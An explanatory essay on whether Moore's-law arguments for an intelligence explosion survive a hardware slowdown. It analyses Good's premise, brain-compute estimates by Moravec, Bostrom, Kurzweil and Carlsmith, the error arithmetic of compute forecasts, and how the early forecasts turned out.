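# Moore's Law and the Singularity: Whether the Hardware Argument Survives a Slowdown, and How Compute-Based Forecasts Have Been Corrected

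## The hardware argument for a singularity

Moore's law originally described the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a microchip. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, pointed out the pattern in 1965, and for decades the price of computing also fell exponentially. A "singularity" here means an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to far more than human intelligence as AI systems design better successors. The hardware argument infers a singularity from Moore's law. A forecaster estimates how much computing human-level intelligence needs, then extends the trend to find the date when that much computing will be cheap.

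If chip progress slows, the predicted date of the singularity becomes doubtful. It is less clear whether a slowdown also casts doubt on the singularity itself, because the parts of the argument do not all depend on the trend in the same way.

Carl Shulman, of the Singularity Institute, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, set the parts out in a conference talk in 2010, in order to examine them. Sandberg's summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), gives the argument roughly as follows:

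1. Moore's law will make human-level processors cheap by some date, for example 2040.
2. Once such processors are cheap, it will take at most another 30 years for somebody to build human-level AI.
3. That AI will in turn set off an intelligence explosion.
4. So there will be an intelligence explosion by 2070.

The figures are placeholders and vary between versions. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), the paper that came out of the talk, allows two decades for the software, where the summary allows three. Its version of the argument concludes with human-level AI before 2060, not an explosion. In the summary's version, adding 30 years to 2040 already gives 2070, which leaves no time for the third step. Either human-level AI sets off the explosion almost immediately, or one of the first two steps has to finish early.

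Premises 1 and 2 together imply a date for human-level AI, while premise 3 concerns what follows its arrival, whenever that is. A person can accept either claim without the other, and the philosopher David Chalmers comes close to accepting only premise 3. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) takes the intelligence explosion very seriously but considers hardware extrapolation a poor guide to its timing, because he thinks the biggest bottleneck is finding the right algorithms. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, and for his argument took "before long" to mean "within centuries". A slowdown in chips matters a good deal to a forecast that names 2070 but barely affects one as loose as his.

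### What has to double

"Moore's law" in premise 1 is ambiguous about both what doubles and how quickly. Bostrom discusses both ambiguities in a note to *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). Moore first observed that circuit density was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. The actual pace varied between the two. Moore was counting transistors in a given area, but most people who cite him care about speed, and Bostrom's own main text gives the law as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months. The difference didn't matter while density and speed rose together, but it does once chips stop improving in every respect at once. For future progress, Bostrom proposed restating the law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar.

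In the strict sense, Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip. In the loose sense, it is about price-performance, which is the computing speed or number of operations that a dollar buys after inflation. Premise 1 needs the loose sense, since its conclusion is that human-level processors will be cheap. Either trend can continue without the other. Engineers might stop shrinking transistors and still get more computing out of each dollar through better chip designs. Or they might keep packing more transistors onto each chip after the price per transistor has stopped falling, in which case the strict law would still hold but would not support the argument.

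The inventor Ray Kurzweil built his case on this gap. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he expected the strict law to end by 2019 but price-performance to keep growing. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He counted integrated circuits as the fifth technology to carry the trend, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and expected a sixth to take over. His data show that the loose trend is older than the chip. They give weaker support for a handover to a sixth technology, because there had been only four handovers so far and the plot uses famous machines. Bostrom also noted that the trend had outlived several technologies, but he was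 much more cautious. He gave Moore's law about fifteen years of predictive power, to roughly 2012. He wrote that computers might well keep improving after that, but that anyone arguing they would had to consider what is physically feasible. An argument made in 2010 that relies on a date of 2040 needs the trend to hold for thirty years, twice as long as Bostrom allowed.

Exponential growth means that a quantity is multiplied by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and the doubling time is how long it takes to grow by a factor of two. If a dollar buys an amount $C_0$ of computing today and the doubling time is $T$, then after $t$ years it buys

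$$C(t) = C_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}.$$

A quantity that doubles every twelve months grows by a factor of 1,024 in ten years. If it doubles every eighteen months, it grows by a factor of about 100, and if it doubles every two years, by a factor of 32. People have called all three rates Moore's law.

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Older forecasts use similar units. Bostrom counts "ops", and the roboticist Hans Moravec, in works such as Moravec (1998), *Power and Presence*, counts millions of instructions per second. These units are not strictly interchangeable, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty about the brain's computing power.

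### Running a mind and training one

A "human-level processor" is a machine fast enough to *run* a mind, which means doing as many operations per second as the brain does, or as an equivalent program would need. *Producing* that mind through machine learning, in which a program acquires its abilities from data or experience, first requires training, and the computation for training is measured as a total number of operations. The early forecasts mostly estimated the rate needed to run a mind. Bostrom recognized that a brain-sized network would have to learn, perhaps as a child does, by interacting with adults, and he noted that the time needed to train a network with backpropagation, then as now the standard method, rises steeply with its size. But his estimate of the hardware requirement covers only running a brain.

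A machine that can run a mind may be far too slow to train it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that running a mind takes $10^{15}$ FLOP/s and training it takes $10^{27}$ FLOP in total. A machine just fast enough to run the mind would need $10^{12}$ seconds, or more than 30,000 years, to train it. Premise 1 could be true, with a human-level processor on every desk, and still only an organisation that could buy a vast number of those processors would be able to do the training.

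The same numbers support premise 3. A developer who wants to finish training in 100 days needs about $10^{20}$ FLOP/s of hardware. Once training ends, the same hardware can run about 100,000 copies of the trained system. So a large workforce of machine researchers could appear soon after the first one, without any new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from a similar conclusion, that shortly after AI can do AI research by itself, it should be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today.

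### From cheap processors to human-level AI

Sandberg thought premise 1 "pretty plausible" and premise 3 moderately plausible. Critics usually attack premise 2. Having fast hardware doesn't mean knowing how to use it, and the premise assumes that somebody will work that out within a few decades of being able to afford the machine.

Moravec made the best case for the bet in the 1970s, while trying to get a computer to see on a mainframe that was far too slow. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) put the shortfall relative to the human nervous system at a factor of a million. He noted that the price of an electronic function had been dropping tenfold every five years, and concluded that the gap could close in about a decade. He argued that this should help because brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known but took too much computing power to be practical,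 so researchers spent their effort looking for more efficient methods that might not exist. With more power, they could try rival schemes that had been impractical and learn from the results, as aircraft designers refined their wings once they had engines strong enough to get clumsy machines off the ground. On this view, better hardware leads to better software. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) states that the performance of AI machines tends to improve at the pace at which AI researchers get faster hardware.

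John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's own adviser, held nearly the opposite view. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought existing computers were already sufficient for human-level AI and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, premise 1 is irrelevant, and extrapolating chip prices cannot tell us when human-level AI will arrive.

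Even if Moravec's regularity holds, it is unclear whose hardware it refers to. The economist Robin Hanson raised this with him in 1998, in an exchange archived online by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). Hanson argued that if progress follows the *median* researcher's computer, then giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would speed it up greatly. Perhaps progress instead follows the largest machine that *any* AI researcher can use. The distinction matters in a slowdown because the median researcher's machine improves mainly as chips get cheaper, while the largest machine can also improve through higher spending.

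*Why early singularities are softer* finds that the link between hardware and AI performance is weak in many fields but real in some, including chess and computer vision. It also notes that a billionfold growth in hardware since 1970 had not brought equally radical growth in machine intelligence. That was a fair reading in 2010, but it predates the large neural networks whose gains have come in good part from more training compute, so it should not count for much now as evidence that better hardware does little to improve AI.

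### From human-level AI to an explosion

The third premise is older than the other two and arose separately. The statistician I. J. Good set out most of it in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagines building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then, for a small further percentage of the cost, a baby Newton. The builders would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a much larger and more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow, by which Good meant development far faster than any before it.

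The famous version is in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most later writers date to 1965. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, these could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Chalmers leaves this condition out when quoting the passage, but Vinge (1993), *Technological Singularity*, includes it.

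These steps include no trend in the price of computing. Good expected hardware to improve, but he expected the machine to improve it. He attributed the progress in AI he saw in 1962 to better computers and better programming techniques, "especially the latter". More recent statements of the argument have the same structure. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) describes the singularity hypothesis as the supposition that artificial agents will become able to improve their own intelligence, followed by the claim that it will then grow at an accelerating rate.

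Good's reasoning depends on a favourable rate of return on intelligence. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards its possible failure as the most promising objection to the argument. If a 10% gain in one generation yielded only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would keep rising but level off about 21% above the starting point. Whether returns diminish like this depends on how difficult the research is, and has little to do with the price of a transistor.

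Chalmers's argument relies on hardware at only one point. To argue that the intelligence explosion would happen *soon* after machines pass the human level, he adds the premise that they will be running on hardware much faster than brains. This premise does not require hardware to keep getting faster after that.

People often confuse Good's intelligence explosion with a speed explosion, which does require processors to keep improving. In a speed explosion, which Solomonoff described in 1985, machine researchers design faster processors, run on them, and so finish the next design sooner. Chalmers points out that the two explosions are logically independent, since minds could get faster without getting cleverer, and vice versa. If processors permanently stopped improving, a speed explosion would be impossible by definition, but no step of Good's argument would be affected.

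The premises differ in how much they depend on hardware continuing to improve. Premise 1 clearly requires price-performance to keep rising, at least until it reaches the required level, and the rate of improvement sets the date. Premise 2 is less clear. The 30 years might be time for thinking on machines that are already good enough, or they might include three more decades of cheaper experiments of the kind Moravec had in mind. Premise 3 depends on further hardware progress if the explosion is partly a speed explosion, and perhaps not otherwise.

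## Why a large error in the brain estimate moves the date by only a few years

A forecaster needs three numbers to turn premise 1 into a date: the requirement $R$, which is the amount of computing that human-level AI supposedly takes, the amount $C$ available today, and the doubling time $D$. In these symbols the growth formula above is $C \cdot 2^{t/D}$. Setting it equal to $R$ and solving for $t$ gives

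$$t = D \log_2\frac{R}{C}.$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed, and each takes $D$ years. For example, closing a 1,024-fold shortfall takes ten doublings, or twenty years if each doubling takes two years.

Suppose the true requirement is $k$ times the forecaster's figure. The wait becomes

$$D \log_2\frac{kR}{C} = D\log_2\frac{R}{C} + D\log_2 k,$$

so the date slips by $D\log_2 k$ years. Overestimating today's computing by a factor of $k$ causes the same slip, and mistakes in the other direction bring the date forward by as much. Mistakes in $R$ or $C$ are level errors. Neither $R$ nor $C$ appears in the extra term, so the cost of a level error depends only on its size as a factor and on the doubling time:

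| Level error | Shift if $D$ = 12 months | Shift if $D$ = 18 months | Shift if $D$ = 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 5.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 10.0 years | 13.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 years | 14.9 years | 19.9 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 19.9 years | 29.9 years | 39.9 years |

"A few years" fits the top row. A thousandfold error moves the date by a decade or two, which is still remarkably little for such a bad estimate.

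### Two estimates, a thousandfold apart

The forecasters of the 1990s needed this tolerance because nobody could measure $R$ directly. Moravec started from the retina, whose function seemed straightforward and resembled what robot-vision programs already did. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second. A robot-vision program takes about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 100 million MIPS, or $10^{14}$ instructions per second.

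Moravec checked his brain estimate against Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special-purpose chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the numbers agree. This is weak support because he had no separate evidence for that efficiency. If he had guessed one three-thousandth, he would have concluded from the same match that the brain was a hundred times more powerful.

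Bostrom counted signals instead. He took $10^{11}$ neurons, 5,000 synapses (connections) for each neuron, an average of 100 signals per second through each synapse, and 5 bits of information in each signal:

$$10^{11} \times (5 \times 10^3) \times 10^2 \times 5 = 2.5 \times 10^{17}.$$

He rounded this to $10^{17}$ operations per second, in effect treating one bit as one operation. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain seems to be very redundant. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise.

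The two figures differ so much because Moravec assumed very efficient programs. His estimate leaves only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he admitted is probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind programs that imitate what assemblies of about a thousand neurons do together. Bostrom pointed out that people might learn to write such programs only by first building a whole brain neuron by neuron, in which case the programs would come too late to bring human-level AI forward. Choosing between $10^{14}$ and $10^{17}$ is therefore partly a guess about how soon people will learn to write efficient software.

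### Checking Bostrom's dates

In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer ran at $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ operations per second. Bostrom extrapolated from that machine with doubling times of 12 and 18 months. His dates compare with the formula as follows:

| Requirement | Doublings needed | Formula, 12 months | Formula, 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{14}$ | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
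| $10^{17}$ | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | 2015 and 2024 |
| $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ (unrounded) | 17.3 | spring of 2015 | end of 2023 | – |

The formula reproduces his date of 2004 and comes within about a year of his 2008. For the higher requirement, his dates are one to two years later than the formula gives for $10^{17}$, but they fit the unrounded product well, so he probably used that. Rounding off the factor of 2.5 moves the dates by two years at most.

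The two brain estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand, but Bostrom's dates for them are only 11 years apart with a 12-month doubling time (2004 and 2015) and 16 years apart with an 18-month doubling time (2008 and 2024). For the higher estimate, lengthening the doubling time from 12 to 18 months delays the date by nine years, from 2015 to 2024. Changing the doubling time by a factor of only 1.5 therefore moves the date nearly as much as changing the brain estimate by a factor of about a thousand.

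Bostrom also considered raising his higher figure tenfold. An average of 100 signals per second corresponds to a time resolution of 10 milliseconds, and some of what neurons do might require 1 millisecond. He kept the figure because his other inputs already seemed too high, and he noted that the change would add only three to five years. The formula gives 3.3 and 5.0 years, which matches his estimate.

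Today's computing power $C$ is easier to measure than the brain's, but a forecaster still has to decide which computer to count. Bostrom disregarded a project that aimed to draw $10^{13}$ operations per second from the home computers of a hundred thousand volunteers. Counting it would have made his dates three to four years earlier. Access to the machine matters more, because his dates are for the best supercomputers in the world, and he allowed up to another decade before AI researchers had anything comparable.

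Moravec also doubted that anyone would dedicate a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one human being. He therefore estimated when a brain's worth of computing would cost about $1,000, and put the date in the 2020s. Going from $20 million to $1,000 is a factor of 20,000, or about 14 doublings. The largest machines of 1998 managed a few million MIPS. If "a few" means three, they were another five doublings short of his estimate for the brain, which makes 19 in all. At 12 to 18 months per doubling, the $1,000 equivalent would arrive between 2017 and 2027.

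### Kurzweil's version

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that brain estimates orders of magnitude higher or lower than his would shift his predictions by relatively few years. He thought a factor of 100 would shift them by about six years, and expected that shift to shrink later in the century. A factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings, so six years implies a doubling time of about 11 months.

His own requirement at that time was $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in every connection. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used $10^{16}$ for reproducing the function of all the brain's regions. Simulating the important nonlinear behaviour in every neuron and connection would take more:

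$$10^{11} \times 10^3 \times 10^2 \times 10^3 = 10^{19},$$

where the last factor is the number of calculations for each transaction at a connection. Both works expect $1,000 to buy one brain's worth of computing around 2023, even though the requirement had halved in between. At his growth rates a halving saves less than a year.

The appendix gives dates only for $10^{16}$, but the curve that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines also yields one for $10^{19}$. With $S$ for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the curve is

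$$S = 10^{\,6.00 \,\times\, (20.40/6.00)^{(\text{year} - 1900)/100} \;-\; 11.00}.$$

Kurzweil's curve reaches $10^{16}$ at the end of 2022 and $10^{19}$ in 2031. Raising the brain estimate a thousandfold therefore delays the date by less than nine years, and raising it another thousandfold would add less than eight. With a constant doubling time of one year, each increase would add ten. The delays shrink because his curve is a double exponential, in which the doubling time keeps falling. This is a stronger assumption than Moore's law in either sense, and the most forgiving version of his claim depends on it.

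Kurzweil sets his date for the singularity, about 2045, on a different basis. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument, traces it to the time when the new computing produced in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all of human intelligence today. Kurzweil expected yearly production to equal all of human intelligence in the early 2030s, and AI Impacts finds it unclear why the disruption should wait for the factor of a billion. On his growth assumptions, though, that factor adds only ten to fifteen years.

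### How wide the range really is

The logarithm keeps the change in date small only if the error in the brain estimate has some limit. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed the evidence and consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software, which may be more than the minimum. He compares this to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one, which shows how many bricks suffice but not how few a better design could use. He also doubts that any single number of FLOP/s is "equivalent" to a brain, since people mean several different things by the phrase.

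Carlsmith found estimates between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOP/s plausible. Moravec's figure falls inside that range, and Bostrom's rounded one is at the top of it. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ is enough, and put the chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed at under 10%. He warned that the science was far from settled and that he was not a neuroscientist.

Most published estimates use Bostrom's method of multiplying synapses by firing rates, and they run from about $10^{12}$ to $10^{17}$ in slightly different units. Carlsmith considers many of the firing rates too high and finds an average of 0.1 to 1 signal per second most plausible, compared with Bostrom's 100. With one signal per second and everything else unchanged, Bostrom's product drops to $2.5 \times 10^{15}$. Carlsmith also cautions that these estimates are not independent. If counting signals is the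 wrong approach, they are all wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Carlsmith gives less weight to scaling up from the retina. One objection in his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), is that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. For example, it can anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output suggest $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. These networks may well use more computation than necessary, and Carlsmith was very unsure how they would scale to a full retina.

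Moravec's multiplier is uncertain as well. The brain is between a thousand and a million times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure for the retina therefore gives $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ for the brain, and the figures based on neural networks give $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$.

Carlsmith's main range, $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$, covers a factor of ten thousand, which takes 13 years at one doubling every 12 months and 27 years at one every two years. Going from his $10^{15}$ to his $10^{21}$ takes 20 doublings. Errors of this size make a forecast for this century less precise but don't invalidate it.

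The range is far wider for a detailed copy of a brain. Carlsmith reports estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom made in 2008, which run from $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for a simplified model of groups of neurons to $10^{43}$ for the random behaviour of single molecules. These are 93 doublings apart, which would take 93 years at one doubling a year, the fastest rate anyone calls Moore's law. Hardly anybody thinks that thought depends on the behaviour of every molecule, and matching what a brain can do is easier than copying it. But if a forecaster cannot rule out the upper end of that range, the date remains uncertain by decades, even though it depends only on the logarithm of the estimate.

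### When level errors stay cheap

The formula also assumes that growth continues at the same rate after the predicted date. If the brain estimate is too low, the extra doublings needed come after that date, at whatever rate prevails by then. Bostrom trusted Moore's law only until about 2012. That limit covers his dates for the lower requirement, 2004 and 2008, but not his dates for the higher one, 2015 and 2024. By his own standard, he could not rely on the trend to conclude that a thousandfold error delays the date by 11 or 16 years.

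The doubling time must also be short, because the number of years an error moves the date is proportional to it. If computing power doubled every ten years, a thousandfold error in the brain estimate would move the date by about a century.

An error in the estimate moves the date only slightly if the true requirement also lies below any ceiling on growth. Suppose the computing a dollar buys doubles ten more times, a factor of 1,024, and then stops growing for good. A forecaster who thinks AI needs 500 times today's computing will expect it after nine doublings. If the true requirement is three times higher, or 1,500 times today's computing, the hardware never arrives, whereas without the ceiling the same error would normally delay it by a year or two. It is also possible that no finite amount of computing would be enough on an ordinary computer. Bostrom set aside Stuart Hameroff and Roger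 Penrose's suggestion that the brain relies on quantum effects, which he found implausible. Carlsmith likewise assumed that conventional computers can in principle do the brain's tasks.

Finally, hardware has to be what holds AI back. The formula gives a date only for the hardware. If the software takes longer, human-level AI arrives when the software does, and a better brain estimate doesn't change the date. Kurzweil agreed that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and expected research on the brain to supply the rest in time. AI Impacts objects that he shows this research is "fast" in some sense, but never measures its progress in years or compares it with hardware progress.

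A forecaster who uses the running requirement for a machine that must also learn has estimated the wrong quantity, which is a different sort of mistake. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that takes about $10^{10}$ FLOP to classify one image and took about $10^{19}$ to train. He also observed that in 2020 a $10,000 graphics processor could perform up to $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, and a supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars could perform up to $4 \times 10^{17}$. These machines already met the brain estimates he found most plausible. If one of those estimates is right, $R/C$ for running a mind on the largest machine had fallen below one, and the formula gave no further waiting time. Carlsmith stressed that this did not mean brain-level AI would arrive soon, because people would still have to create and train it.

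### Which errors shrink with time

Hardware forecasts converge in the sense that a forecaster who keeps updating makes smaller and smaller mistakes about growth. If $n$ doublings remain and the forecaster is wrong about the doubling time by $\Delta D$, the predicted date is wrong by

$$n \times \Delta D.$$

An error in the estimated growth rate matters less as hardware gets closer to the requirement. Bostrom's higher requirement was 16 doublings away in 1997, so a six-month error in the doubling time would have shifted the date by eight years. After ten of those doublings, only six would remain, and the same error would shift the date by three years. With one doubling left, it would shift the date by six months. The error itself should also shrink, because each doubling gives forecasters more data for re-estimating the trend.

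Waiting does not reduce a level error in the same way. Suppose a forecaster believes that the brain needs $10^{14}$ operations per second, the true figure is $10^{17}$, and computing doubles every year, as the forecaster expects. In 1997 the forecaster predicts 2004, which is ten years too early. In 2003 the machines are exactly on schedule, so the forecaster still predicts 2004, and the error is still ten years because the growth of computing provides no evidence about the brain.

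To correct $R$, the forecaster needs better neuroscience or evidence of what AI systems can do with a given amount of computing. Without either, the forecaster can discover an error only when the predicted date passes. Neuroscience had not settled the value of $R$ by 2020. Moravec's and Bostrom's estimates differed by a factor of a thousand in the late 1990s, and the range Carlsmith found plausible more than twenty years later spans a factor of ten thousand.

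## The early forecasts and how they came out

Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil each predicted both when hardware would be as powerful as the brain and when a machine would think as well as a person. Readers often confuse the two. Most of the hardware dates can be checked today, but most of the AI dates can't, because they fall between 2028 and 2040.

### What they predicted

Moravec revised his forecast about once a decade. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) estimated that a million dollars would buy a thousand small computers, each somewhat weaker than the PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories. He expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold over the next five years, as microprocessors went into stoves and cars, and another tenfold in the five years after that. A million dollars would then buy the equivalent of a million such machines,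 which was his estimate of the brain's computing power, and human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade".

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), the preface to his book *Robot*, Moravec recounts how his forecast changed after that. Updates of the article predicted human competence in multimillion-dollar computers in twenty years. His 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted it in $10,000 personal computers in forty years, and *Robot* predicted it in $1,000 computers, also in forty years. *Rise of the Robots*, a popular article from about 1999, gives 2040 as the date for a freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities.

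In a 1993 essay, Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based largely on the hardware trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He relied on others for the hardware estimate, reporting that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that machines were ten to forty years from matching the brain.

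Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that by about 2019 $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain has, and that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person through conversation. He has kept the 2029 date since, including in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

| Forecast | Requirement (operations per second) | Date for the hardware | Date for the AI |
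|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | about $10^{12}$ | about 1988, for $1 million | perhaps the 1980s |
| Moravec's updates, about 1980 | about $10^{12}$ | about 2000, in a supercomputer | about 2000 |
| Moravec, *Mind Children*, 1988 | $10^{13}$ | before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 | about 2028 |
| Vinge, 1993 | none of his own | 2002 to 2032 | 2005 to 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | $10^{14}$ | about 2008 in a supercomputer, the 2020s for $1,000 | about 2040 |
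| Kurzweil, 1999 | $2 \times 10^{16}$ | about 2019, for $1,000 | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | $10^{16}$ | about 2023, for $1,000 | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | lower than in 2005 | already past | 2029 |

The *Mind Children* row is the least certain. Its hardware dates come from a passage of the book that later readers have quoted, which mentions a $1,000 computer, whereas Moravec recalls $10,000. If he recalls correctly, he raised the computing requirement tenfold and lowered the price tenfold between 1988 and 1998, which would explain why his forecast slipped ten years. Together these changes called for 100 times more computing power per dollar, which takes ten years at eighteen months per doubling.

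### Checking the hardware dates

Moravec's 1978 forecast failed badly. By the figures he gave twenty years later, one MIPS cost about $10,000 in a mid-1980s workstation and $1,000 in a cheap personal computer of 1990. A million dollars in 1988 therefore bought between 100 and 1,000 MIPS, while his forecast required about a million MIPS. He had started from too low a price, since a one-MIPS machine still cost $100,000 in the early 1980s. The expected hundredfold fall in price also did not happen.

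His revised date of about 2000 for a supercomputer was much more accurate. Moravec recalled that the forecast was conditional on people putting in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. In the winter of 1996–97, ASCI Red became the first machine to pass $10^{12}$ operations per second. It belonged to Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, which wanted it for simulations rather than for building an artificial mind.

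When supercomputers reached $10^{13}$ depends on how they are rated. IBM's ASCI White had a theoretical peak of about $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ in 2000, and Japan's Earth Simulator became the first to exceed $10^{13}$ on the standard supercomputer benchmark in 2002. Each cost over $100 million, well above the $10 million that *Mind Children* had forecast by 2010. But by 2004, as Moravec noted, Virginia Tech had wired together 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than $10^{13}$. The 1998 paper's date for supercomputers was also slightly too late. It expected the largest machines to be more than powerful enough within a decade, and IBM's Blue Gene/L passed $10^{14}$ in 2005.

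The $1,000 forecasts are harder to check, because the speed of a modern chip depends on the number format. A number stored in 64 bits is very precise, while one stored in 4 bits can take only 16 values, and chips get through short numbers much faster. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale in early 2025 at a list price of $999, has these peak speeds according to the company's specifications:

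| Number format | Operations per second | Compared with Moravec's $10^{14}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | $9 \times 10^{11}$ | about 110 times too slow |
| 32-bit | $5.6 \times 10^{13}$ | about half |
| 16-bit | $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ | just enough |
| 4-bit | $9 \times 10^{14}$ | 9 times more than enough |

Supercomputer ratings use 64-bit numbers, and by that standard the card would not even match ASCI Red. Scientific simulation needs that precision, but neural networks don't and are commonly trained with 16-bit numbers or shorter ones, so 16 bits seems the fairest row to use. By that measure, Moravec's forecast for the 2020s came true in about 2025. The card is only part of a computer, and shops have often charged more than the list price, but $1,000 in 1998 was worth nearly $2,000 in 2025, enough to also cover a modest computer to put the card in.

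Moravec's forecast came true through specialised chips, a route he doubted. In the discussion of his 1998 paper, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen objected that the cheap machine did not have to be a general-purpose computer. Moravec conceded that graphics hardware was already a good example, but he thought the advantage of such chips might not last. It has lasted. A 16-core desktop processor running at 5 billion cycles per second, with about three ordinary instructions per cycle in each core, executes about $2.4 \times 10^{11}$ instructions per second. That is still about 400 times short of his forecast, if it is counted in the general-purpose instructions he had in mind.

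Moravec also left a margin in his forecast. *Rise of the Robots* gives the shortfall of a typical personal computer as a factor of a million, or 20 doublings, and reports that computing per dollar had doubled every year in the 1990s. That pace would have closed the gap in 20 years, but Moravec gave 30 or 40, the time 20 doublings take at eighteen months to two years each.

Kurzweil left no such margin. He expected $1,000 to buy $10^{16}$ operations per second by about 2023, and in 16-bit numbers the 2025 card falls short of that by a factor of about 90. His fitted curve had risen to $5 \times 10^{16}$ by 2025, which makes the gap a factor of nearly 500. The curve passes the card's actual speed in late 2016, so real hardware was about eight years behind his forecast. A slightly different brain estimate would not have helped much. This is a clear rate error, because he had assumed that the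 doubling time would keep shrinking and it didn't.

### Checking the AI dates

Moravec's first two dates for human-level AI are the only ones in the table that have fully passed, and both were wrong. He also made some nearer-term predictions that can be checked. *Robot* and *Rise of the Robots* describe four generations of "universal robot", about ten years apart, with the minds of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. The lizard-level robot was due in 2010 and was supposed to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. By 2010 people could buy a robot that vacuumed, but it did none of the other chores. Moravec had warned that his timescale was probably too fast for the short run and too slow for the long run.

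The other forecasts are still open. Vinge's runs until 2030 and Kurzweil's until 2029. In late 2026 the strongest AI systems can prove new mathematical results, write substantial programs, and outperform most people in many kinds of intellectual work. But their abilities are uneven, and researchers do not agree that any of them is human-level in every area. Both forecasts look less absurd now than they did to most researchers when Vinge and Kurzweil made them.

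Vinge also predicted that, if the Singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. The world would have very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". He saw a hardware slowdown mainly as a symptom of AI having failed. Some hardware trends did slow in that decade, but AI kept improving, so a slowdown was weaker evidence of failure than he supposed.

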